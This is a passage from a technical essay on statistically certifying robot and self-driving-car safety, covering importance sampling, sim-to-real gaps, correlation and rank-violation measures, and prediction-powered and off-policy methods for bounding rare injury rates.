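Lee also describes a differential version, which looks for disturbances that make one system fail but not another. This is useful after retraining. A developer who has fixed a policy's grip on wet cardboard can run the old and new versions and search for scenes in which only the new one hits somebody.

When a simulator has a finite number of possible disturbances, the probability of the most likely failure is only a lower limit on the failure rate, since the robot fails at least that often. A certifier needs an upper limit. Suppose the most likely accident in the warehouse has a probability of one in a billion per hour, a thousand times below the target. If 10,000 other accidents are about as likely, the robots will injure people at about ten times the target rate.

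### Mapping where failures lie

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a preprint by a single author at a company in Seoul, maps where robot arms fail at picking up and placing objects. Kim first ran 20,000 simulated trials of two arms with scripted controllers, spread evenly over ranges of conditions such as the object's weight and the number of obstacles. Kim then ran 10,000 more trials of one arm, a Franka Panda, in the ranges where it had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. Trials in these ranges are the most informative because the outcomes of very easy or hopeless trials are predictable. All the trials ran on one workstation in under 14 hours.

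Kim fitted a curve to the Franka results to show where the arm succeeds half the time. For an object that weighs m kilograms, it does so when the coefficient of friction is

(1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

A 100-gram object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43. For a 1-kilogram object, the formula gives 0.82, although Kim's text has 0.62. Kim also suggests using the Franka arm only where friction is above 0.49, a threshold from the same data. But the arm still fails half the time at that threshold, so it is a strange limit for normal operation.

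To get a workplace's failure rate from a map like this, an operator would have to know how often the robot meets each condition there. The scripted Franka succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread trials, 63.9% of those near the boundary, and all of a separate set of 68 industrial scenes. Suppose a robot drops 1% of boxes in one region of the map and 30% in another. It would drop 3.9% overall in a warehouse where 90% of the boxes lie in the first region and the rest in the second, but 27.1% if those shares were reversed.

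Kim proposes a pass-or-fail gate that allows no collisions, but 68 scenes without a collision would rule out only collision rates above 4.3%, even if the scenes were a random sample of the robot's work.

In the preprint, seven trained models each failed all 68 scenes. One was a version of GR00T N1.6 that had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in a different simulator. Kim concludes that benchmark scores do not predict whether a robot is ready for industry. That may well be right, but a fault in the connection between the models and the simulator could have produced the same result. The models failed even the easiest scenes, and Kim had to convert their outputs into joint movements with fixed scaling factors. Kim argues that the scripted controller's perfect score rules out such a fault, but a script presumably doesn't use the camera images or the conversion, so the fault wouldn't have affected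 it. The preprint also gives two different collision counts for one of the models, 8 and 14. Kim plans 500 trials on a real arm to check the map. The comparison between the simulators deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

### Getting a rate from unusually hard tests

Importance sampling lets a tester make failures common in the tests and still calculate how rare they are in use. Suppose a robot hurts someone only when a tall box blocks its camera and a worker steps backwards into its path during the same run. Each event happens in one run in 1,000, and the two are independent, so the robot causes harm in one run in a million. If the tester sets up the simulator so that each event happens in half of the runs, a quarter of the runs end in harm.

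The tester can calculate the true failure rate from that quarter because they know exactly how much more common the simulator makes each condition. Each is 500 times as common as in reality, so a run with both is 250,000 times as common. The tester therefore counts each harmful run as 1/250,000 of a failure, or 4 × 10⁻⁶. The true rate is a quarter of that, or 10⁻⁶.

In general, if a scene x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the test, its weight is p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs. The table shows how much work this saves if the tester wants a standard error of 10%, meaning the estimate is typically off by about a tenth.

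| | Ordinary runs | Each condition set to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that end in harm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4 |
| Weight of each harmful run | 1 | 0.000004 |
| Runs needed | 100 million | 300 |
| Harmful runs observed, on average | 100 | 75 |
| Time at one minute per run | 190 years | 5 hours |

The tester still needs to see roughly a hundred failures, as with any precise estimate, but sees them 250,000 times as often.

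#### A failure the sampler never visits

The saving depends on the tester knowing where the failures are. Suppose the robot also misjudges distances near pallets in reflective wrap, and injures someone this way in one run in 100,000. The true rate is now 11 in a million. If the simulator never generates reflective wrap, the 300 runs will still give an estimate of about one in a million, which is about an eleventh of the true rate. The standard error will be as small as before, and nothing in the results would make the tester suspect a problem.

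Including the wrap at its ordinary frequency makes the estimate correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but the tester runs it once and will almost certainly get a figure that is too low, because there is only a 0.3% chance that a wrap accident turns up in 300 runs. If one does, there is a one in four chance that it happens in a run where the camera is clear and the worker stands still. The tester has made such runs rarer than they are in use, so each has a weight of about 4, a million times that of a run with both a blocked camera and a worker stepping backwards. A single wrap accident in a run with a weight of 4 raises the estimate to 1.3%, about 1,200 times the true rate.

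### Self-driving cars in hostile traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known use of importance sampling on a complicated machine. The University of Michigan group trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to behave normally most of the time and make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, at selected moments. They kept track of how likely each move was in real traffic so that they could weight the resulting crashes accordingly.

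Training such traffic is difficult because nearly every moment on a road is uneventful, and an algorithm learns almost nothing useful from uneventful moments. The researchers deleted them from the training data and joined up the rest, which is why they call the method dense. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. An algorithm trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

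In their basic test, the car drove 400 metres along a simulated two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in normal traffic and about once in 312 in the trained traffic. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, the researchers needed 190 million tests in normal traffic but an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. They also drove a real car on two test tracks, with a computer adding the other vehicles to what the car perceived. They report that the trained traffic made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster across all the experiments.

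The study also contains an example of the hidden bias. In one version, the researchers trained the traffic on data it had generated itself. Crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate came out below the true crash rate. This could happen if the traffic became very good at causing one type of crash and stopped causing others. The researchers solved the problem by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed driving policy.

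The researchers could recognise the bias because they already knew the crash rate from ordinary simulation. They ran 234 million tests in normal traffic, which at the reported rate would include about 37 crashes, enough to check the faster method to within about a third. A developer who needs importance sampling because ordinary tests would take too long can't make this check. The two results that agreed also both came from simulation, so they apply to real roads only as far as the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

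A later paper, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. In *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, Bates describes Mcity 2.0, a test facility that builds on this research with funding from the US National Science Foundation.

### A guarantee, and what it costs

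In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) try to protect the estimate against failures the tester has missed. One of the researchers works at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. DNV sums up the method as "find, target, certify" in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

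A program first learns roughly where the robot fails. After each simulated run, it updates a statistical model of the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and usually makes the next run near that boundary, where the model is least certain. Some of the runs are random, in case there are failures elsewhere. The tester then draws a share α of the test runs from the region where failures seem likely and the rest from ordinary conditions. This mixture prevents any run from having a weight above 1/(1 − α), so a single surprise can't overwhelm the estimate. With N runs, average weighted failure Z and sample variance V, the failure rate is at most

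Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

with confidence 1 − β. Unlike a standard error, this is a genuine upper limit, and it holds even if the program has mislocated the failures.

The researchers tried it on two simulated systems. In the first, a car had to brake behind another. They computed the supposedly safe distances and speeds assuming hard braking, then tested them with gentler braking, and the car crashed in about 0.8% of cases. Their upper limit on the failure rate approached this figure faster than one from ordinary sampling. In the second, a small drone had to stay within a range of heights, and it failed about 1.37% of the time. After a million runs, the new method gave an upper limit of 1.38%, while ordinary sampling gave 1.43%. The new method's limit was still correct even though the program had missed some of the drone's failures when it drew the boundary.

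This is a modest gain, and neither failure rate is low by the warehouse's standards. The formula also shows that the guarantee would require many runs there. To establish with 95% confidence that the robot fails at most once in a million runs, the last term alone requires about 10 million runs, even if none fail, with the α of 0.15 that the researchers used for the drone. The ordinary zero-failure test needs 3 million.

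A tighter formula could reduce the 10 million, but not to anywhere near 300. A failure outside the targeted region can show up only in the runs from ordinary conditions, where it is as rare as before. Targeting therefore lets a tester measure known failures with far fewer runs, but ruling out other failures still takes as many ordinary runs as it did without targeting.

That may be feasible in simulation, where ten thousand simulators could finish 10 million one-minute runs in 17 hours. On a warehouse floor, the same runs would keep a hundred robots busy for more than two months, with people in their way. A developer would therefore get the guarantee from simulation, but it would cover only the scenes that the simulator can generate, not hazards that nobody thought to include.

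DNV acknowledges that the limit is valid if the simulator is realistic enough and the tester has the right frequencies for ordinary use. The Michigan group took its frequencies from large records of real driving. A warehouse operator would have to find out how often boxes block cameras and how often workers step backwards, and errors in these figures would make the result wrong too. If both happen twice as often as the operator believes, the robots will hurt people four times as often as estimated.

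Assuming that the two events are independent is riskier still. Workers may pile boxes higher and look behind themselves less in the last half hour of a busy shift. If a worker steps backwards in 10% of the runs in which a box blocks the camera, the robot causes harm in one run in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate. More simulated runs would not reveal the mistake, because the simulator generates the two events independently.

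## How well does simulation predict what a real robot will do?

A simulation can be wrong about how often dangerous conditions coincide, and also about what happens when they do. The simulated robot might stop in time where the real one would hit a worker, or drop a box that the real one would hold. Engineers call such differences between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap. The larger the gap, the less a certifier can learn from simulated runs.

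### What a simulator has to reproduce

Contact is hard to simulate because a small error in friction or shape can decide whether a grip holds. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on data from real robot arms. The researchers gave each object a friction value typical of its material instead of measuring it. When they varied the weight of a drink can and the friction of the gripper and drawers, success rates changed by up to 15%, but the ranking of the policies barely changed, which is good enough for choosing between them. But a tester needs to know the contact force to find out whether a pushed box would bruise a shoulder or break it, and a simulator can reproduce every successful grasp while getting the forces wrong.

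Camera images cause a different kind of error, because a policy may react to details that a person would ignore. In SIMPLER, a policy called Octo-Base never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its default colours, but it succeeded in 29% of trials with one of the recoloured arms. When Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to zero, and that of another policy, RT-1-X, fell from 76% to 52%. NVIDIA, which sells simulation software, acknowledges that simulated images are not yet as good as real ones.

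A real robot also acts on slightly outdated images, and its parts wear. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of moving a camera in *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA. On two simple tasks, their best policy succeeded in 85% of runs after they shifted the external camera, but in only 60% after they shifted the wrist camera. A knock or a loose bracket could shift a camera on a working robot. Tests in a simulator that always places the camera exactly as designed would not reveal the problem.

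People are probably the hardest thing to simulate. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) singles out humans and soft objects as difficult for conventional simulators. Simulated workers follow a script or a model of past movements, so a simulation may miss a real worker grabbing at a falling box, or starting to walk closer to the robots after a few uneventful months.

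Simulation errors about people, delays and contact forces matter most for predicting injuries, but they may hardly affect task success. Suppose the real robot reacts a tenth of a second later than the simulated one. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels another 15 centimetres before it starts to brake. It still delivers its box, so its success rate looks the same, but it could hit a worker standing within those 15 centimetres.

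### Comparing simulated and real scores

Testers usually check a simulator's predictions with paired trials, running the same scene once in simulation and once on the physical robot. They do this for several policies and compare each policy's two success rates.

One measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, r, which shows how close the points lie to a straight line when each policy's simulated success rate is plotted against its real one. Any perfect upward line gives an r of 1, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still get an r of 1. The
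 result also depends on which policies the testers include, because small random errors can change r a lot when all the policies perform about equally well.

Li and colleagues therefore added a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, the tester finds all the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real difference in success rate among them. The MMRV is the average of these differences:

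MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

Here N is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and j runs over the policies that simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to i. If there are none, policy i contributes zero. Swapping two policies that succeed 20% and 80% of the time therefore raises the measure much more than swapping two that succeed 60% and 62% of the time. Later work uses the same two measures, including *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that generates test scenes automatically.

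Neither measure requires the simulated success rates to be right. The table gives SIMPLER's results for opening a drawer, converted into failure rates.

| Policy | Failure rate on the real robot | Failure rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 19% | 40% |
| RT-1, 15% of the way through training | 30% | 54% |
| RT-1-X | 48% | 70% |
| RT-2-X | 67% | 84% |
| Octo-Base | 85% | 99% |

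The simulator ranks the six policies correctly, with an MMRV of zero and an r of 0.98. One of the six never succeeded in either setting. For the other five, the simulator overstates every failure rate, by between 14 and 24 percentage points. On average, those five succeeded half the time on the real robot and 31% of the time in simulation. Each real figure comes from only 27 trials, so chance could explain some of the individual gaps, but it is unlikely to explain the average gap.

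A developer could rely on the simulator to choose between these policies, but an operator couldn't rely on it for a failure rate. Subtracting a fixed correction wouldn't solve this, because the simulator's error differs between policies. When the task was to close the drawer, the same simulator understated the success rates of four of the five policies but overstated that of RT-1-X by 15 points. RT-1-X ranked first in simulation but third on the real robot, and the MMRV rose to 0.12.

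The sixth policy was a version of RT-1 from the start of training. The operators stopped its drawer trials on the real robot after two runs because they feared it would damage the robot. Its reported success rate is zero, the same as a robot that stood still would get.

### Simulators built on physics

SIMPLER compared simulated and real results in about 1,500 paired evaluations, covering two types of robot, eight tasks and up to six policies per task. On the three main tasks, r averaged 0.92 and the MMRV 0.06. The team had put a good deal of work into matching the real setting. They replayed recorded commands and adjusted the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed the same path as the real one. They also placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the drawers and the robot. In one experiment with drawers, matching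 the images this way cut the average gap between simulated and real success rates from 27 points to 14.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER matched the results of human-run trials less closely than automated trials on real robots did. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators on nine tabletop tasks, using five newer policies, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The researchers changed the lighting, layout, instruction wording or objects, and checked whether the simulators still predicted the policies' real scores. The average correlation (r) between simulated and real scores was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. Each combination of policy, task and type of change had only five real runs. Even pooled over nine tasks, each real score is uncertain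 by up to about 15 points either way, so some of the simulators' apparent errors may be due to errors in the real rankings.

The same comparison looked at why the policies failed, which is important for stress-testing. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes of layout. REALM reproduced that order. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance by far the most, so an engineer using it to look for weaknesses would have concentrated on the wrong one. Briefly training the policies on data from the simulator raised REALM's average r to 0.88. This may help developers, but a certifier would then be testing a modified copy of the policy, unless the robot ran that copy too.

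RoboLab is larger, with 120 tasks, five policies and ten simulated runs of each policy on each task. Yang and colleagues compared the RoboLab results of four of the policies with their ratings in RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. Both benchmarks ranked the four policies in the same order, but that would happen by chance one time in 24. The correlation was 0.68, and with four data points a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 0.99. RoboArena's ratings also only measure how policies perform relative to one another, so they can't show whether the best policy's 28% success rate in RoboLab is close to its real one.

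Another approach is to reconstruct the scene from photographs or video, which makes the simulated images look more like the real ones. According to NVIDIA, setting up a single scene this way can take more than an hour. Photographs also don't show how heavy an object is or how much a drawer sticks, so somebody still has to supply the weights and the friction.

### Simulators learned from video

A learned world model is a neural network that takes the robot's current camera images and a planned movement, and generates video of what the cameras should see next. The policy responds to that video with another movement, and the cycle repeats. Unusual scenes are much easier to try this way because nobody has to model each object by hand. But the network has no explicit laws of physics built in, so it can generate physically impossible events.

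Choromanski and colleagues adapted Veo, Google's video generator, to simulate a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of one policy on five tasks and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt a policy's performance most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success. But each episode lasted only eight seconds, and the model simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else.

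Other world models err in the opposite direction, making tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this in both models it tested, comparing three policies on three tasks with five real runs of each combination. *DreamTrue* (2026) suggests one reason is that a model may generate a video of the robot completing the task even after a failed grasp. *DreamTrue* reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but measured it against a physics simulator rather than a real robot.

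*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation between predicted and real results, with an r of 0.98 and an MMRV of 0.002 across six policies, each tested in 90 matched sessions. Its world model was given each policy's sequence of actions, so the result shows that the model can predict what follows from known movements. A certifier also needs to know how the policy would move in response to the generated images. *PlayWorld* (2026) let the policies respond to those images and reports an r of 0.88, based on 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy. The failures it predicted also broadly matched the real ones.

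Computing shortcuts can make a simulator rank policies incorrectly. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies on 17 tasks in several world models. When the researchers generated the video in two refinement steps instead of ten, some of the models ranked two of the policies in the wrong order. A certifier would therefore have to keep the simulator's settings constant, as well as its version.

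### Injuries and near misses

These comparisons scored whether the robot completed its task, or how far it got. None of them measured injuries or near misses. RoboLab records dropped objects and gripper collisions in simulation, but its real-world check covers only the overall scores. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a world model used to evaluate policies should preserve their "risk profile" as well as their ranking and success rates, but the key measure it defines is a correlation between success rates.

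Choromanski and colleagues came closest to testing for harm. They edited images to add hazards, then looked for scenes in which the policy did something dangerous. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. Like most stress tests, this one doesn't measure how often the robot would cause harm, and a few confirmed examples don't show how many dangers the model missed.

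Success rates are also far too coarse for the warehouse target, since even DreamTrue's remaining error of 7.1 points amounts to 71,000 runs per million. A simulator that understates success can understate danger too, because a simulated arm that fails to reach the red block won't touch the hand beside it, whereas a real arm that reaches the block might.

### Assessing a simulator for a stated use

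Engineers in other fields use a more demanding process, called credibility assessment, to decide whether to trust a simulation. NASA and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publish standards for it. The assessor first writes down which decision the simulation will support and what range of conditions it must cover. Engineers check that the software solves its equations correctly, then compare its predictions with physical measurements across that range. They report how far off the predictions could be, allowing for errors in the inputs, the measurements and the model. ASME's standard for medical devices calls for stronger evidence when a decision depends heavily on the simulation or when a wrong decision could do serious harm.

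In the warehouse, the simulator's stated use might be to predict how far the robot travels after it detects a person, on dry concrete, at up to 1.5 metres per second and with up to 20 kilograms on board. Suppose it predicts 0.42 metres, with an assessed error of up to 0.06 metres. The certifier should assume 0.48 metres, which only just meets a limit of 0.5 metres. A wet floor or a 30-kilogram box would be outside the assessed range, so the certifier would need new measurements.

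Judged this way, SIMPLER's results from 2024 support using it to rank policies like RT-1 on tasks like opening drawers. The weaker results from 2026, with other tasks and policies, suggest this support doesn't extend far beyond those policies and tasks. Neither set of results would justify using SIMPLER to estimate an injury rate.

### Will better simulators close the gap?

Simulators are improving quickly, and the gap could plausibly become small enough to ignore for many purposes. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a world model that combines vision with touch. In a comparison with real trials of three policies on four tasks, training the model with additional information about the physical state of the scene raised the average r from 0.60 to 0.89. Choromanski and colleagues expect more varied data on physical interactions to fix the invented objects. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models*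 (2026), argues that such models can already serve as "high-fidelity verification tools" before deployment, but accepts that predicted and real success rates don't always match.

Developers can also tie their simulations more closely to real events. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes a program that takes the log of a real drone flight, searches for a simulated scene that reproduces the flight, and then alters the scene to make it harder. ANYbotics, which makes four-legged robots, tried the method for six months. The method uncovered faults that manual testing had missed, and the company now uses it as a check before each release.

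However, engineers can check a simulator only where they have real data. A reconstructed flight is well supported because they can compare it with the flight log. Each change to the scene moves it further from anything that has happened, and the most dangerous scenes usually have the least data. To check a simulated injury rate directly against the warehouse target, the operator would need roughly the 3 million real hours that the simulation was supposed to save. Statistical methods such as SureSim can correct a simulator's bias, but they still require some real trials to pair with simulated ones.

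The best answer to this objection is to check each part of the simulation separately. Engineers can measure braking distances on many floors, strike an instrumented dummy to check contact forces, and film workers to see how they move around the robots. These checks are convincing for braking and contact, because the same physical laws apply to collisions nobody has seen yet. They are less convincing for a learned video model, which may be accurate in familiar scenes and wrong in new ones. They are weakest for people, whose behaviour depends partly on the robot. Workers filmed beside a slow prototype may behave differently around a hundred fast machines.

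Companies whose robots have already worked among people for a long time are best able to validate a simulator of accidents. Waymo could compare simulated injury crashes with a record of 271 million driverless miles, but the maker of a new warehouse robot has no such record.

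## What can be proved by combining simulated and physical trials?

A developer with no accident record can still use paired trials to correct a simulator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a general statistical method, of the same name, for such corrections. The method is designed for studies in which correct answers are hard to obtain but a machine-learning system can easily supply guesses. Astronomers might, for example, classify a few hundred galaxies by eye and leave the rest to software. For a robot, the physical trials provide the correct answers and the simulated runs provide the guesses.

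The developer runs n scenes both in simulation and on the robot, and N more scenes in simulation only. The estimated success rate is

(average of the N simulated results) + (average of real result − simulated result over the n pairs)

Suppose the simulated robot succeeds in 84% of 10,000 runs. In 100 paired trials, each run both in simulation and on the real robot, the simulated robot succeeds 83 times and the real one 79 times. The real robot does 4 points worse, so its estimated success rate is 84% minus 4 points, or 80%. This estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is, because the same bias shows up in the paired trials. A poor simulator only makes the estimate less precise.

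### What a paired trial is worth

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the variance of the estimate as

σ_f²/N + σ_ε²/n

where σ_f² is the variance of the simulated results and σ_ε² is the variance of the paired differences. With unlimited simulation, the first term disappears. A developer who used only physical trials would have a variance of σ_Y²/n, where σ_Y² is the variance of the real results. Each paired trial is therefore worth σ_Y²/σ_ε² ordinary ones.

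If the robot succeeds 80% of the time both in reality and in simulation, each set of results has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance of the differences depends on the correlation ρ between the paired results:

0.16 + 0.16 − 2ρ(0.16) = 0.32(1 − ρ)

At a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference between simulated and physical outcomes is 0.064, compared with 0.16 for physical outcomes alone, so each paired trial gives as much precision as 0.16/0.064 = 2.5 ordinary ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is also 0.16, so the simulation adds nothing, and below 0.5 it makes the estimate less precise.

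*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this problem by giving the simulated results less weight. The tester multiplies every simulated result, in both parts of the formula, by a number λ between 0 and 1 (*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2024). Setting λ to 0 ignores the simulation, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. In this example, the best λ equals the correlation ρ, and the variance of the differences falls to 0.16(1 − ρ²).

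| Correlation | Trials in which simulation and reality disagree | Worth of a paired trial, full weight | Worth of a paired trial, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22.4% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 6.4% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 1.6% | 10 | 10.3 |

For this method, simulated and physical results must correlate trial by trial, so that the simulator predicts which individual trials a single policy will fail. Simulator developers usually report a different correlation, based on the average scores of several policies. A simulator could get every policy's average exactly right and still have a trial-by-trial correlation of zero if it put the failures in the wrong scenes.

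### A test with a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robots and called their version SureSim. They used a Franka Panda arm and about 120 real objects, most of them toy kitchen items. Software built a 3D model of each object from a single image so the researchers could repeat every physical trial in simulation. They also used about 2,100 virtual objects from a public collection for simulations with no physical counterpart.

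One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested how well it handled other objects. The other was π₀, a general-purpose model that they had trained further to put seven kinds of object in a box. The researchers gave both policies partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp. Each experiment used 60 paired evaluations, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 random draws from their data.

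| | Tomato policy | π₀, four starting positions | π₀, without the hardest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Correlation between real and simulated scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Extra simulated evaluations | up to 700 | about 2,100 | about 2,100 |
| Physical trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

For the tomato policy, SureSim reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Saving a quarter of the trials means that each paired trial is as informative as about 1.3 ordinary ones. The formula above gives 1.9 for the variances Badithela and colleagues report, but it is an approximation for large samples. SureSim's intervals are wider because they are valid for samples of any size. The physical work also involved more than 60 attempts, because each evaluation of the tomato policy averaged five attempts with the same object.

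The experiment in which SureSim saved no physical trials is the most relevant to certification. With the hardest starting position excluded, π₀ scored 98% on the real arm, and the simulator could not predict the few remaining failures. The differences between paired real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so using the simulation would only have added noise. This is a single experiment, and a better simulator might have done better. But a robot that is ready to deploy should rarely fail, and a simulator can help certify it only by predicting those rare failures.

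SureSim's intervals rest on two main assumptions: all the scenes must be independent draws from the conditions the developer cares about, and the developer must choose at random which of them to run physically. The experiments met these assumptions only approximately. The 120 objects represented everything the robot might have to pick up, and the extra virtual objects came from a different collection, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real ones. In the experiment with four starting positions, π₀'s average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the extra ones. The formula therefore lowers the estimate for the real robot from 0.825 to about 0.78. This estimate is too low if the extra objects were harder to pick up than the real ones. If they had been easier, the estimate would have been too high, and the developer couldn't have detected the error from the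 interval.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) proposes a similar protocol for testing robots, which uses 3D Gaussian splatting to recreate the real scenes in simulation.

### The limit for rare injuries

Simulation can save physical trials when a robot fails often. It can't do so when the tester has to show that injuries are extremely rare. Call an injury "missed" if it happens on the real robot but the same scene ends safely in simulation. Every real injury either also happens in simulation or is missed, so

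real injury rate ≤ simulated injury rate + rate of missed injuries

The tester can measure the simulated injury rate as precisely as the available computing power allows, but can detect injuries the simulator misses only in paired trials. If n paired trials drawn from the conditions of use contain no missed injuries, the tester can use the zero-failure rule to conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of missed injuries is below about 3/n.

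Even if the simulation shows no injuries, the warehouse operator needs 3 million paired hours to show that the fleet meets its target of one injury per million hours, the same number as without a simulator. If the simulation shows 0.2 injuries per million hours, the operator must show that the simulation misses no more than 0.8 per million hours, which takes 3.75 million paired hours.

A cleverer formula can't get around this. Suppose nobody ever gets hurt in one warehouse, while in another a robot injures somebody slightly more than once per million hours, in a way the simulator never reproduces. The simulated results are the same for both, however many hours the operator simulates. After 2 million paired hours, the dangerous warehouse has about a 13% chance of a clean record, identical to the safe one's. A method that certifies the safe warehouse on this evidence would also certify the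 dangerous one about 13% of the time, so it can't provide 95% confidence.

The large-sample formula for prediction-powered inference can hide the problem because it estimates the variance of the paired differences from the data. If the operator's first 14,400 hours pass without an injury in either reality or simulation, every difference is zero, and so is the estimated variance. If the additional simulations also contain no injuries, the interval shrinks to a single point, and the operator appears to have proved that the injury rate is exactly zero. The approximation works only when the sample contains enough disagreements between simulation and reality to estimate the variance.

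A good simulator can still improve a safe robot's chance of passing. Suppose the target is one injury per million hours, the fleet's true rate is half that, and the simulator reproduces 90% of the injuries without adding false ones. The simulated rate is then 0.45 per million hours, which leaves 0.55 for injuries the simulator misses. To pass, the operator needs about 5.5 million paired hours without a missed injury, and the fleet has a 76% chance of achieving this. An ordinary test that allows one injury takes 4.7 million hours, and the same fleet has slightly less than a one-in-three chance of passing it. However, the operator would have to reconstruct millions of hours of real work in the simulator, and two or three people would probably be seriously injured during the trial.

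### Testing a new policy on an old one's records

An operator that already has a safe policy in service can use that policy's records to test a replacement. Tangri and Calliess (2026) propose a method for this, called Dejavu, in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. The developer trains the new policy in simulation, but the test uses only data from the old policy's operation in the real setting.

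Dejavu reweights the old records, as in importance sampling. Suppose a robot can either keep moving or slow down when a worker appears, and the old policy keeps moving 50% of the time while the new one would do so 60% of the time. A recorded run in which the robot kept moving gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and one in which it slowed gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If a run has many decisions, the program multiplies their ratios. The weighted average of the recorded harm then estimates how much harm the new policy would have caused. This calculation doesn't use the simulator, so a bad simulator can't make an unsafe policy pass. It can only produce worse candidates, which take more data to approve or never pass.

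After each batch of records, the program calculates an upper bound on the new policy's expected harm, and it approves the policy once that bound is low enough. The bound remains valid however often the program checks it. Over a long series of updates, a bad policy could still get through by luck, so Dejavu divides a fixed allowance for error among all future deployments, in shares of a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, which add up to one. In the experiments, the allowance was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the original policy was unsafe. Dejavu therefore guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that no policy ever deployed exceeds the harm limit.

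Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu only in simulation, on three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot steering around hazards, and a character crossing a frozen lake with icy tiles. The "real" setting was a second simulation with different parameters, such as motor gains 10–30% higher for the two robots. Over 20 repetitions of each task, Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its allowance and improved performance more than two other methods that also did so. A method that trained directly in the "real" setting performed better still but often deployed unsafe policies.

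The guarantee covers an average in which later harm counts for less. In the experiments, each step counted 1% less than the one before, so an injury 500 steps into a run would count less than 1% as much as one at the start. The guarantee also assumes that the product of the weights never exceeds a set cap, about 2.7 in these experiments. When it does, the program reduces it to the cap and may underestimate the harm. Tangri and Calliess report that 80% of the total weight remained after this reduction for the runner, 92% for the hazard course and 98% for the lake. All of it would have remained if the assumption had held, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to these experiments. Separate checks did find that the deployed policies were safe about as often as promised.

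Dejavu offers a way to gather evidence about a new policy without exposing anyone to it, but it doesn't get below the 3/n limit either. Tangri and Calliess derive a minimum for the average amount of data an approval takes. Suppose a warehouse hour counts as 1 if it includes a serious injury and 0 if it doesn't, with no discount for later harm. With the same cap on the weights and a 5% chance of error, that minimum is about 16 million hours of the old policy's records, even for a new policy that would never hurt anybody. A hundred robots working day and night would take more than 18 years to supply them. After each approval, the program discards the records and starts again.

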